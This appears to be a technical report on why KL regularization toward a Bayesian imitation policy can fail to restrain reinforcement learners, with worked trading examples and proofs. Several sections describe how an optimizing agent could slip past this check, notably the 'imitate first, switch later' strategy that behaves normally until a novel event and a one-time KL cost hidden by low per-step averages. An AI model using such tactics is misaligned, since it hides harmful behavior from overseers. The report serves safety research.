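# Why KL regularization toward a Bayesian imitation policy can fail to prevent unsafe behavior

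## Background: penalizing departure from an imitated policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts an artificial agent so that its actions receive higher numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. KL regularization is a common restraint on reinforcement learning. Designers choose a familiar policy, usually a learned imitation of people, and penalize the agent for departing from it. They measure the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the best-known case, developers first train a language model to predict text that people wrote, then train it further on a reward, with a penalty for departing from the original predictor.

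*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this restraint can fail when the imitation is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over many hypotheses about the people it imitates. The argument uses standard mathematics: the KL divergence, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and the guarantee for Bayesian prediction.

### Rewards that nobody wants maximized

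Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the reward they give an agent is a proxy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in an abstract that appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). If an agent is tasked with winning money on the stock market and its objective counts only money, nothing in the objective weighs against causing a market crash along the way. Such an agent does little harm if it is a mediocre trader but might do a lot if it is a very good one.

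Cohen and colleagues cite two earlier general results that support the example. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that when a world has limited resources, maximizing a function of only some of its features can, in plausible settings, turn out arbitrarily badly for someone who also cares about the others. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne studied very capable agents and concluded that any behavior that makes maximal long-term reward nearly certain must include extensive control over threats to the agent, including people. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, start from a similar worry, that reinforcement learners can reach high reward through novel strategies nobody intended. If all this is right, in many settings a safety measure must at least keep the agent away from near-maximal reward.

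KL regularization is meant to prevent unsafe behavior, though it sacrifices some performance. It involves three policies. The *trusted policy*, or demonstrator, is the people (or the system) whose behavior designers take to be free of the bad outcomes they want to avoid. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the demonstrators avoid those particular outcomes, so the demonstrators may be mediocre in other respects. The *base policy* is the one the agent is penalized for departing from. Ideally it would be the trusted policy itself, but nobody has a formula for what a group of people would do in every situation, so it is usually a model trained on a record of what those people did. The *proposed policy* is the one the optimizer produces.

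In the stock-market case, the trusted policy might be that of a firm's careful human traders. The base policy would be a model that predicts their next order, and the proposed policy would be that model after it has been trained to increase profit.

### Measuring the departure

For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes, the definition is

KL(p||q) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) ), summed over all outcomes x.

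KL(p||q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from p, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the outcome is under p than under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. Cohen and colleagues interpret KL divergence as expected evidence. If the proposed policy produces a series of actions, and an observer tries to tell from them which of the two policies is acting, KL(proposed||base) is the amount of evidence for the proposed policy that the observer should expect to collect.

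Now take a single decision with two outcomes. The trader either sells everything at once or does something ordinary. The base policy gives the fire sale a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the proposed policy gives it one half. Then

KL(proposed||base) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999) = 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats.

Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

KL(base||proposed) = 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.5) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.5) = −0.006 + 0.691 = 0.685 nats.

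So KL is not symmetric, and the gap widens as the base policy makes the fire sale rarer while the proposed policy stays at one half:

| Base probability of the fire sale | Nats, proposed policy first | Nats, base policy first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.76 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.67 | 0.69 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.69 |

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies because it averages over the actions of whichever comes first. If the proposed policy holds a fire sale half the time and the base policy almost never does, the fire sale gets half the weight in the average when the proposed policy comes first, but almost none when the base policy does. Regularization therefore puts the proposed policy first. As long as the KL is finite, the proposed policy can't produce any outcome that is impossible under the base policy.

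KL regularization gives limited protection against outcomes that are merely rare under the base policy, because the KL divergence needed to make an outcome likely grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Making a one-in-a-million action certain takes ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, and raising its probability to about 9.5% takes a single nat. Cohen and colleagues write that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely under this method, but this depends on how much KL divergence the agent is allowed.

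### A penalty or a budget

The usual way to apply the measure is to subtract it from the reward. Write R for the reward and β for the price of one nat. The optimizer then looks for the proposed policy that maximizes

E[R] − β × KL(proposed||base),

where E[R] is the expected reward under the proposed policy. This problem has an exact solution:

proposed(y) = base(y) × exp( R(y)/β ) / Z.

Here y is an outcome (an action or a whole response), and Z is the sum of base(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all outcomes, so dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimizer multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward.

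One way to find the formula is calculus. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) takes that route: set the derivative of the objective with respect to each probability to zero, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and the logarithm of the proposed probability comes out as the logarithm of the base probability plus R/β plus a constant. A shorter proof, which also shows that no other policy does as well, comes from Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. Give the name "tilted" to the policy in the formula. Putting the formula into the definition of KL shows that, for any policy q,

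E[R] under q − β × KL(q||base) = β × ln Z − β × KL(q||tilted).

The left side is the objective. On the right, the first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when q is the tilted policy. The tilted policy therefore maximizes the objective. According to Dymetman, control theorists knew this exponential form by 2007, and researchers training language models largely rediscovered it.

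Suppose the fire sale earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the base policy again gives the fire sale a probability of 1 in 1,000. The best policy then chooses the fire sale 0.27% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2, and 96% at β = 0.1. Because the tilt is exponential in 1/β, a modest change in β can turn a rare action into the usual one. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so one can't judge the strength of the penalty from β without knowing the scale of the rewards.

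A hard budget avoids this dependence on scale. The optimizer maximizes E[R] subject to KL(proposed||base) ≤ b, where b, the KL budget, is the largest total KL allowed. Dymetman proves that any other policy with the same expected reward as the tilted policy has a larger KL from the base policy. The best policy under a budget is therefore also a tilted one, with β low enough to use the whole budget, unless the highest reward can be reached with less. In the fire-sale example, a budget of ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, is enough to sell everything with certainty, whether the reward for doing so is 1 or 1,000.

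Quantilization, which Taylor proposed, is a related way of staying near a base distribution. The agent picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by reward, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

### Adding up over an episode

So far there has been only one decision. An agent makes many, and the quantity that matters is the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole sequences of actions. A chain rule makes this easy to handle:

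KL over the episode = the expected sum, over all steps, of the KL at each step given the history up to that step.

The expectation is over histories that the proposed policy produces. The rule holds because the probability of a sequence is a product of step-by-step conditional probabilities, and a logarithm turns that product into a sum. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) uses the same rule to measure how well a predictor does on a growing sequence of data.

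An agent also receives observations between its actions, and these come from the world, whichever policy chooses the actions. Cohen and colleagues count only the actions toward the KL total and take the maximum over everything the agent might observe, so a limit on that maximum holds however the world responds.

A limit on the total KL divergence does not restrict how the divergence is distributed across actions. With a limit of 10 nats over 100 actions, an agent could depart slightly from the base policy at every action, by 0.1 nats each time. It could also use all 10 nats on the first action and then follow the base policy exactly for the other 99. Ten nats is enough for the agent to take, with certainty, an action that the base policy would take with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

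### The Bayesian imitator

In the theoretical argument, the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, a predictor with a finite or countably infinite list of hypotheses about the demonstrator. Each hypothesis is a complete rule for predicting the next action from the history so far. Each also has a prior weight, a positive number that expresses how plausible it is before any data arrive, and the weights sum to one. One natural choice gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.

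As the demonstrator acts, the weights change. The posterior weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it gave to everything that has happened. The imitator's prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under these posterior weights:

imitator(action | history) = Σ posterior weight of h × h(action | history), summed over all hypotheses h.

This average is the Bayesian mixture. Suppose the list has just two hypotheses about the traders, each with a starting weight of one half. The first is that they never hold a fire sale, and the second is that they hold one on a tenth of all occasions. After 20 occasions without a fire sale, the record has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 0.12, under the second. The posterior weight of the second hypothesis is now about 0.11, so the imitator assigns a probability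 of about 1.1% to a fire sale on the next occasion.

The probability the mixture gives to a whole sequence is the sum, over hypotheses, of the hypothesis's prior weight times the probability it gives to that sequence. The standard guarantee for Bayesian prediction follows from this, and Hutter derives it in a few lines in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*. We assume that the trusted policy is one of the hypotheses, with prior weight w. This assumption is called *realizability*.

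1. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w × trusted(sequence). So imitator(sequence) ≥ w × trusted(sequence), for every sequence.
2. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln( trusted(sequence) / imitator(sequence) ) ≤ ln(1/w).
3. The inequality holds for every sequence the trusted policy can produce, so it also holds on average over those sequences. That average is the KL divergence: KL(trusted||imitator) ≤ ln(1/w).

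The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence. If the truth had a prior weight of one in a million, the imitator's total error is at most 13.8 nats. By the chain rule, this total is the expected sum of the per-step errors. Those errors are non-negative, so their sum can stay below a fixed limit forever only if they shrink toward zero. In the two-hypothesis example, if the traders never hold fire sales, the total error is 0.58 nats after 20 occasions and can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69).

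A weaker guarantee holds even if the true demonstrator is missing from the list. Ryabko notes that the mixture's total error then exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior weight. The bound's usefulness depends on how accurate the best hypothesis is.

But the guarantee covers only one direction of the KL divergence. KL(trusted||imitator) averages over what the demonstrators actually do, so an imitator scores badly if it gives too little probability to something they do, but loses very little by giving a small probability to something they never do. Hutter points out that the ratio of the mixture's probability to the true one tends to 1 along the sequence the truth generates, but that no such statement is possible for other continuations. His example has two hypotheses about a rare symbol. At step t, the true one gives it probability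 1/(2t³) and the false one gives it 1/(2t²). As long as the symbol does not appear, the data barely distinguish the two hypotheses, and the ratio of the mixture's estimate to the true probability keeps growing. With equal prior weights, this ratio exceeds 400 by step 1,000, while the total KL(trusted||imitator) stays below 0.69 nats.

For safety, designers want to keep the KL divergence in the other order, KL(proposed||trusted), small. It averages over what the optimized agent does, so it is large when the agent favors something the demonstrators would almost never do. With a Bayesian imitator as the base policy, the regularization limits KL(proposed||imitator) and the prediction guarantee limits KL(trusted||imitator). KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so designers cannot combine these two limits to bound KL(proposed||trusted) as they could with distances.

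## An imitator with three hypotheses, worked by hand

A small example shows how much an agent can differ from the people it is supposed to resemble when designers have only those two limits. The example is original to this report and does not come from Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose the firm's exchange halts trading and then reopens, for the first time in the traders' record. The agent can now trade as usual (A), stay out of the market (B), or place fake orders that push the price around (X). The imitator has three hypotheses about what the traders do after a halt. Under hypothesis 1, which is true, they always choose A. Under hypothesis 2 they always choose B, and under hypothesis 3 they always choose X. The hypotheses agree about everything before the halt, so their posterior weights are in the same ratio as their prior weights. Let the posterior weights be 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

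The imitator therefore gives A a probability of 90%, B 9% and X 1%. For a single choice:

- KL(trusted||imitator) = ln(1/0.90) = 0.105 nats
- KL(always X||imitator) = ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats
- KL(always X||trusted) = infinity, because the traders never choose X

The imitator is good by the usual standard. But an agent that always chooses X has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, while its divergence from the traders is infinite.

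### Why the two limits do not combine

Cohen and colleagues state the general point as Proposition 1. For any positive ε, KL(proposed||base) and KL(trusted||base) can both be at most ε while KL(proposed||trusted) is infinite. In the proof, the trusted policy is a coin that never lands heads, and the base and proposed policies are the same coin, which lands heads with probability ε/2 (or 1/2 if ε is more than 1).

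1. KL(proposed||base) is 0, because the two policies are identical.
2. KL(trusted||base) is ln(1/(1 − ε/2)), which is less than ε. For ε = 0.01 it is about 0.005 nats.
3. KL(proposed||trusted) is infinite, because the proposed policy sometimes produces heads and the trusted policy never does.

The proof is sound, but the failure it demonstrates is small. With ε = 0.01, the coin lands heads once in 200 tosses, and the divergence is infinite only because KL is infinite for any excluded outcome, however rare. Very small limits on KL do keep harm rare. If the traders never choose X and KL(trusted||base) is at most 0.01 nats, the base policy gives X a probability of at most 1%, and an optimizer allowed 0.01 nats of divergence from the base policy can raise that to about 2.7%. Cohen and colleagues consider their general theorem more concerning than this proposition.

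For some families of distributions, limits of this kind do combine. *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this for three Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. If the KL from the first to the second is ε₁ and from the second to the third is ε₂, both small, the KL from the first to the third is at most about ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂). Two steps of 0.01 nats add up to at most about 0.04 nats. This result doesn't apply to the traders, because they rule out X and a Gaussian never rules out any outcome. It also requires a limit on KL(base||trusted), while the prediction guarantee limits KL(trusted||base).

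### One choice, then a thousand

Suppose the reward is highest for X. The best the optimizer can do with a limited budget is to raise the probability of X to some value p and shrink A and B in proportion. The KL is then

p × ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.99).

Setting this equal to 2 nats gives p ≈ 0.58. So a budget of 2 nats takes X from 1% to about 58%:

| KL budget (nats) | Highest possible probability of X |
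|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 93% |
| 4.6 | 100% |

If the agent faces the same choice 1,000 times, the total KL depends on whether the imitator updates its hypotheses when the optimizer acts, which the example has not yet specified.

Assume first that the imitator updates on the agent's actions as if the traders had chosen them. The first X adds 4.6 nats to the KL divergence. Hypotheses 1 and 2 gave X probability zero, so Bayes' rule reduces their weights to zero and raises hypothesis 3's to 1. The imitator now predicts X with probability 1, so further X's add nothing, and the total for 1,000 X's is still 4.6 nats.

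If the imitator does not update on the optimizer's actions, the weights stay at 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Each X then adds another 4.6 nats, and the total is about 4,600.

| | Imitator updates on the agent's actions | Imitator does not |
|---|---|---|
| First X | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Each later X | 0 | 4.6 nats |
| X 1,000 times | 4.6 nats | about 4,600 nats |
| A 1,000 times | 0.105 nats | about 105 nats |

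The argument against KL regularization depends on this difference. If every X added 4.6 nats to the KL divergence, even a limit of 100 nats would give real protection, because it would hold X to about 8% of the 1,000 choices. With an imitator that updates, only three sequences are possible (all A, all B or all X), and their probabilities are again 90%, 9% and 1%. The KL calculation is therefore the same as for a single choice. A limit of 4.6 nats is enough to allow X every time, and 2 nats allows a 58% chance of a thousand X's in a row.

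### Whose actions count as evidence

An imitator seems to make a mistake if it learns about the traders from something the traders did not do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyzes this mistake and calls it self-delusion. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model of the expert's behavior correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. Suppose the model then chooses a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. If it conditions on its own choice as if the expert had made it, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it chose, although the correct probability is one half.

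Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices from outside the process the model describes. Such an action carries no information about what the expert knew, although its consequences may. In the trading example, the weights would stay the same after any number of X's unless the market's response was informative, so each X would incur the KL penalty again.

Cohen and colleagues' imitator keeps one set of weights for predicting actions and another for predicting observations. Every past action updates the first set, including those the optimizer chose. By contrast, the imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) updates only on actions the demonstrator chose.

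The assumption that all actions count has a parallel in ordinary language models, which predict the next word from the whole transcript, including the parts they wrote themselves. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured one effect of this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a transcript in which an agent had made a faulty call to a software tool and received an error message. Among four candidate actions, the probability of making the same faulty call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the call's presence in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect. The log-probability of the faulty call rose by about 17 nats, so an agent penalized for departing from such a model could receive a penalty about 17 nats smaller for repeating the call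 than for making it the first time.

Gumaan attributes the effect to copying, which is different from inferring that the demonstrator makes such calls, and the models are tiny by current standards. Still, the result is consistent with the argument that once an action is in the transcript, more actions of the same kind incur little KL penalty.

Treating actions as interventions also has a drawback. The imitator in the example would never settle on one hypothesis during the episode and would keep choosing A 90% of the time. An agent that behaved exactly like the traders for 1,000 choices would accumulate 105 nats, as the last row of the table shows. To permit normal trading, designers would need a budget at least that large, unless the traders supplied new demonstrations.

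### The one-time price in general

Nothing about the bounded total is special to three hypotheses. The inequality behind the guarantee for Bayesian prediction holds for every false hypothesis on the list as well as for the true one. So if h is any hypothesis with weight w at the start of the episode, and the imitator updates on all actions,

KL(h||imitator) ≤ ln(1/w),

however long the episode lasts. Ryabko remarks that the constant in this kind of bound depends only on the starting weight and not on what generates the data. An optimizer can therefore generate the data by acting out h. The inequality that makes the imitator a good predictor of the traders also makes it cheap to behave like anyone the imitator thinks the traders might be.

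The example also works when no hypothesis rules out any action completely. If each hypothesis gives its favored action 98% and the other two 1% each, and the agent follows hypothesis 3 for 1,000 choices, its total KL from an imitator that updates is still 4.6 nats. Its total KL from the traders is about 4,450 nats instead of infinite. The imitator becomes nearly certain of hypothesis 3 after a few X's instead of one.

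Real imitators only approximate the Bayesian mixture, and this can raise the KL penalty for repeating X. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor for which the total KL(mixture‖predictor) is at most η bits. They prove that its total error on data from a hypothesis with weight w is at most about 1.58 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w) bits. With w = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the limit is about 26 bits, or 18 nats, compared with 4.6 nats for the exact mixture. The extra term η/w is large for unlikely hypotheses because a predictor can be badly wrong on a very improbable branch and still be accurate overall. For instance, it might go back to guessing after the first X. Li and Teng show that such an extra penalty can occur. A flawed imitator may therefore restrain the optimizer more than a perfect one, though not by design, and under their assumption the total KL penalty remains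 finite however many times the agent repeats X.

### Why a low average is no comfort

Developers often track KL per step, but that average is nearly useless as a warning when the agent incurs the KL only once. In the example, 4.6 nats over 1,000 choices averages 0.0046 nats per choice. Over a million choices the average is a thousand times smaller, yet the agent still chooses X every time. With an imitator that does not update, an average of 0.0046 nats would limit X to about 2.1% of choices. The same average can therefore occur whether the agent drifts slightly toward the harmful behavior or chooses it every time. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues advise people who train language models to think in terms of total KL.

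Trained models offer a partial parallel. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter language model with two versions of it that were trained further by reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. One version's predictions barely differed from the original's at more than 83% of token positions (a token is a word or piece of a word), and the other's at more than 98%. Yet the few positions that differed accounted for the improvement. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's choices into the original model's answers progressively recovered the gains, and the reverse substitution brought accuracy back down to the original level.

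These changes improved performance in mathematics and did no harm, and the team measured them with a symmetric divergence related to KL. The changes were scattered through the answers, though largest on average near the beginning, rather than being a single switch followed by repetition that adds no KL. Even so, the average divergence across tokens can be close to zero when a few decisions have changed the outcome.

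### Ignorance, search and price

Ignorance, an optimizer and a one-time price each do separate work in the example.

The imitator is uncertain because the halt is new. If, in the version with 98% and 1%, the traders had already made ten decisions after earlier halts and chosen A each time, each decision would have cut the odds of hypothesis 3 against hypothesis 1 by a factor of 98. Following hypothesis 3 would then incur a KL divergence of about 50 nats instead of 4.6. More demonstrations of a situation make the imitator safer in that situation, but they do little for the next unfamiliar one.

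The imitator's ignorance would do limited damage on its own, because an imitator that updates and acts without an optimizer would place fake orders throughout the episode with a probability of 1%. The optimizer makes this unlikely outcome likely by searching for high reward at low KL, which requires no information about the imitator's hypotheses. If staying out of the market earned the most, the same search would lead to hypothesis 2, at a KL of 2.4 nats.

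Even with an ignorant imitator and a strong optimizer, a small KL budget can produce a lasting change only if the KL penalty is incurred just once. If the imitator does not update on the agent's actions, the penalty recurs with each deviation, and an optimizer with 2 nats for the whole episode can raise the expected number of X's only from 10 in 1,000 to about 17.

The example assumes that the harmful hypothesis has a weight of 1%. If the weight were one in a billion, doing X would still add only 20.7 nats of KL divergence, but if it were zero, any finite limit on KL divergence would rule X out. The general theorem gives a reason for the weight to be above zero. An imitator that considers every computable hypothesis must give some weight to simple behaviors, and a simple behavior can often earn very high reward.

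## The ideal imitator: a near-optimal policy at a bounded price

To get from three hypotheses to a general theorem, Cohen and colleagues give the imitator every hypothesis that a computer program can express. The resulting predictor is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s as an ideal method for predicting any sequence. These hypotheses include one under which the traders place fake orders, so its presence doesn't have to be assumed, and its weight is what matters.

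### Every program is a hypothesis

In Cohen and colleagues' version, each hypothesis is a program that reads the history and an infinite string of random coin flips, then outputs the next action. The probability it gives to an action is the fraction of coin-flip strings on which it outputs that action. Some programs run forever on some inputs, so a program's probabilities form a *semi-distribution*, which can sum to less than one.

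A program that is n bits long has a prior weight of 2^−n. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. The programming language has to be one in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, because otherwise the weights could add up to more than one. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives a compact form of the definition. The probability of a string x is

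M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

To predict the next symbol, divide M of the extended string by M of the string so far.

Data alone cannot determine which of several equally well-fitting hypotheses is right, so a learner needs a prior preference among them, such as one for short programs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18, observed at three points, f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same observations and gives f(0) = 9. In total, 19^16 functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). A preference for short programs favors f(x) = x but still gives the second function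 some weight. The theorem relies on hypotheses like the second function, which match the demonstrators on every recorded occasion but differ in some new situation.

The description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, written K. A string of a million zeros has a small K, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K close to a million. For an event E, K(E) is the length of the shortest program that reads a history and outputs whether E has happened, and for a utility function U, K(U) is the length of the shortest program that computes U. Running time does not count, so a short program that needs a trillion years to finish is still simple.

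### The theorem

Let U be the agent's total reward over an episode, and suppose that an event E happens for the first time at time t. In the trading example, E could be "the exchange has reopened after a halt". Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues is that for any value v below the highest expected utility achievable from then on, there is a policy π with an expected utility above v and

KL(π||imitator) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v × P(history)) + d bits.

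P(history) is the probability the mixture assigned to everything so far. The constant d depends on the programming language but not on U, E or the history. The KL covers all actions from time t to the end of the episode, but the bound does not contain the episode's length.

The agent predicts the world's responses with the same kind of mixture, and expected utility in the theorem is calculated from those predictions. So π is near-optimal under the agent's model of the world, which could be wrong.

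### The proof, step by step

The idea is to take every program on the list and add a clause: "after E, optimize".

1. Take any program s. Write a new program s′ that runs s as long as E has not happened. Once E has happened, s′ computes a near-optimal policy for U and follows it.
2. Besides the text of s, the new program needs a test for E, a definition of U, a target that tells the optimizer when to stop searching, and some fixed code to join the parts. So s′ is longer than s by at most B = K(E) + K(U) + K(target) + d bits, and its prior weight is at least 2^−B times the weight of s.
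3. Until E happens, s and s′ give the same probability to everything in the history. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so when E first happens, the weight of s′ is still at least 2^−B times the weight of s.
4. Do this for every s. The posterior weights of the original programs sum to 1, so those of the new programs sum to at least 2^−B.
5. After E, all the new programs follow the same policy, π. Together they contribute at least 2^−B × π(actions) to the mixture. Therefore imitator(actions) ≥ 2^−B × π(actions), for every sequence of actions, however long.
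6. Taking logarithms, log₂( π(actions) / imitator(actions) ) ≤ B. The KL divergence is an average of this quantity, so it is at most B bits.

The last two steps use the same inequality as the trading example, with 2^−B in place of the 1% weight on fake orders. Step 3 requires E to be new. If E had happened before and the demonstrators had carried on as usual, s would have predicted their actions better than s′, and the weight of s′ would have fallen.

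The target in step 2 accounts for the oddest term in the bound. The optimizer's search improves with computing time but gives no signal when it has finished, so the program stops as soon as it finds a policy that exceeds the target. The target is v × P(history) because a program can approximate expected utility multiplied by P(history) steadily from below, but not expected utility alone.

This product may be tiny, but a rough description of it takes few bits. Writing it in binary, keeping the first seven significant digits, and recording the position of the leading digit gives a result within 2% of the exact number. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a self-delimiting code for a positive integer n, such as this position, takes about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂(n+1) bits plus a constant. The target then takes about 23 bits plus a constant if the product is about 2^−1,000, and about 35 bits plus a constant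 if it is about 2^−1,000,000, so a long and improbable history hardly raises the bound.

### What 60 bits amounts to

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 60 bits, though nobody has calculated the real value. The imitator then gives the near-optimal policy's actions at least about a billionth of a billionth of the probability that the policy gives them. Even a fraction this small offers little protection, because 60 bits is only 41.6 nats, which averages 0.0042 nats per action over 10,000 actions.

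Converting bits to nats means multiplying by ln 2, but the 2024 version of the paper divides the sum by log 2 in its statement of the theorem. With natural logarithms, that turns 60 bits into 86.6, about twice the 41.6 nats that the proof supports, so the printed bound is true but looser than necessary.

### Imitate first, switch later

The bound applies from the moment E happens, and an agent can wait for that moment. Cohen and colleagues point out that if the optimization isn't urgent, a valid strategy is to imitate the base policy until something unprecedented happens and only then start optimizing. By the chain rule, perfect imitation before the switch adds nothing to the total KL, so the whole budget is still available when E happens. The agent doesn't have to cause E, and events in the world add nothing to the KL. An overseer who compared the agent with the base policy before the switch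 would find no difference.

The agent can wait for a particular time step, since reaching one is itself an unprecedented event. The description length of this event is that of the step number, up to an additive constant. Some large numbers have short descriptions. For example, 1,048,576 is 2^20.

Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 2 generalizes this. As t grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come after time t grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below log t and even log log t. The proof uses a 1970 theorem by Zvonkin and Levin about the simplest number above t.

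The proposition doesn't limit the wait, though, and the simplest event ahead may come long after the agent's episode ends. Powers of two give a more practical estimate, because the next one always arrives by the time the history has doubled in length. After a million steps, the next is 2^20, whose exponent takes about 9 bits in the integer code above. After a trillion steps, the next is 2^40, whose exponent takes about 10 bits, so a millionfold increase in experience raises the bound by less than 2 bits.

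This is why more demonstrations help little. In the trading example, every normal decision after a halt raised the KL of placing fake orders, because its hypotheses didn't allow the traders' habits to change. The ideal imitator also considers hypotheses such as "the traders act normally after the first 1,000 halts and start optimizing at the 1,001st". A record of 1,000 normal halts fits that hypothesis perfectly. The 1,001st halt is an unprecedented event, and specifying the number 1,001 adds about 17 bits, or just under 12 nats, to the description length. In the version of the trading example where each hypothesis gives its favored action 98% probability, the same 1,000 demonstrations would raise the KL of placing fake orders to about 4,590 nats.

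### Measuring novelty, and using it for caution

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how new a moment is by its *stopping complexity*, the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. A low stopping complexity means that the moment is easy to distinguish from everything before it. A moment's stopping probability is the chance that a randomly generated program halts exactly there. These probabilities sum to at most one along any one history, so at most 1,024 moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1,024 or more. Very novel moments are therefore scarce, but a single one is enough for an agent that is waiting to switch.

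The same reasoning can make an agent more careful. In Ebtekar and Cohen's design, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward of −L for some large L. For any event E that has never happened, some hypotheses predict a reward of −L forever after it, and no past data count against them. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, those hypotheses lower the agent's expected value so much after E that the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. The optimizing policy therefore never triggers E before a mentor has.

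Strange hypotheses give an optimizer more options when it is restrained by an open-minded imitator, but in this design they count against acting. The drawback is that the agent can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so the guarantee that blocks a simple catastrophe can also block an achievement beyond the mentors' abilities.

### Total variation distance does worse

Another way to limit departures is to bound the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If the distance is 5%, the probability of any outcome differs by at most five percentage points between the two policies. Total variation distance is easier to interpret than KL divergence and, unlike KL, is always finite.

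Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that an optimizer under such a limit makes an action more likely than the base policy did only if that action maximizes the expected proxy reward. The proof is by contradiction. If the optimizer had raised the probability of a worse action, we could move a small amount of probability from a sequence containing that action to a sequence of optimal actions. Removing this probability brings the policy closer to the base policy, and adding it elsewhere moves the policy away by no more than the same amount, so the limit still holds. But the expected reward is now higher, so the original policy wasn't the best one available.

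A limit on total variation distance can fail even when the base policy is perfect. If the base policy is the careful traders themselves, who never place fake orders, and fake orders maximize profit, then an optimizer under a 5% limit can trade normally in 95% of episodes and place fake orders throughout the rest. Any finite limit on KL from the traders would rule that out, because they give fake orders a probability of zero. A KL penalty also raises the probability of all sufficiently rewarding actions in proportion to their base probabilities, so some of the increase goes to ordinary good trades. Total variation counts added probability the same however likely the action was under the base policy. Cohen and colleagues conclude that KL is the better regularizer for safety, but its main advantage concerns outcomes the base policy makes impossible, and an imitator that considers every program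 treats very little as impossible.

### From a policy that exists to one that an optimizer finds

Theorem 1 shows that a near-optimal policy π exists within KL divergence B of the imitator, but not that any training method would find it. If the KL budget is at least B, an ideal optimizer would find a policy whose expected utility is at least as high as π's, and therefore close to the maximum. That policy might not be π, and a weak optimizer might find neither.

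The theorem also does not establish that the near-optimal policy is harmful. That conclusion requires the separate premise that near-maximal proxy reward is dangerous, which work on incomplete objectives and on control over threats to the agent supports. If the reward captured everything designers care about, Theorem 1 would be good news, since a policy could perform excellently while staying close to human behavior.

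LessWrong readers debated this premise when they discussed Cohen and colleagues' paper. One commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards can probably also extrapolate what normal behavior would be. The next commenter disagreed, arguing that judgments of reward may extend further than examples of behavior. People could sensibly reward a machine for winning at chess or curing malaria even if it took steps that no person would take. Chess supports this point because the rules determine who has won. Stock market profit is a less trustworthy measure, and the theorem is worrying only for rewards like that.

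### Would a smaller budget help?

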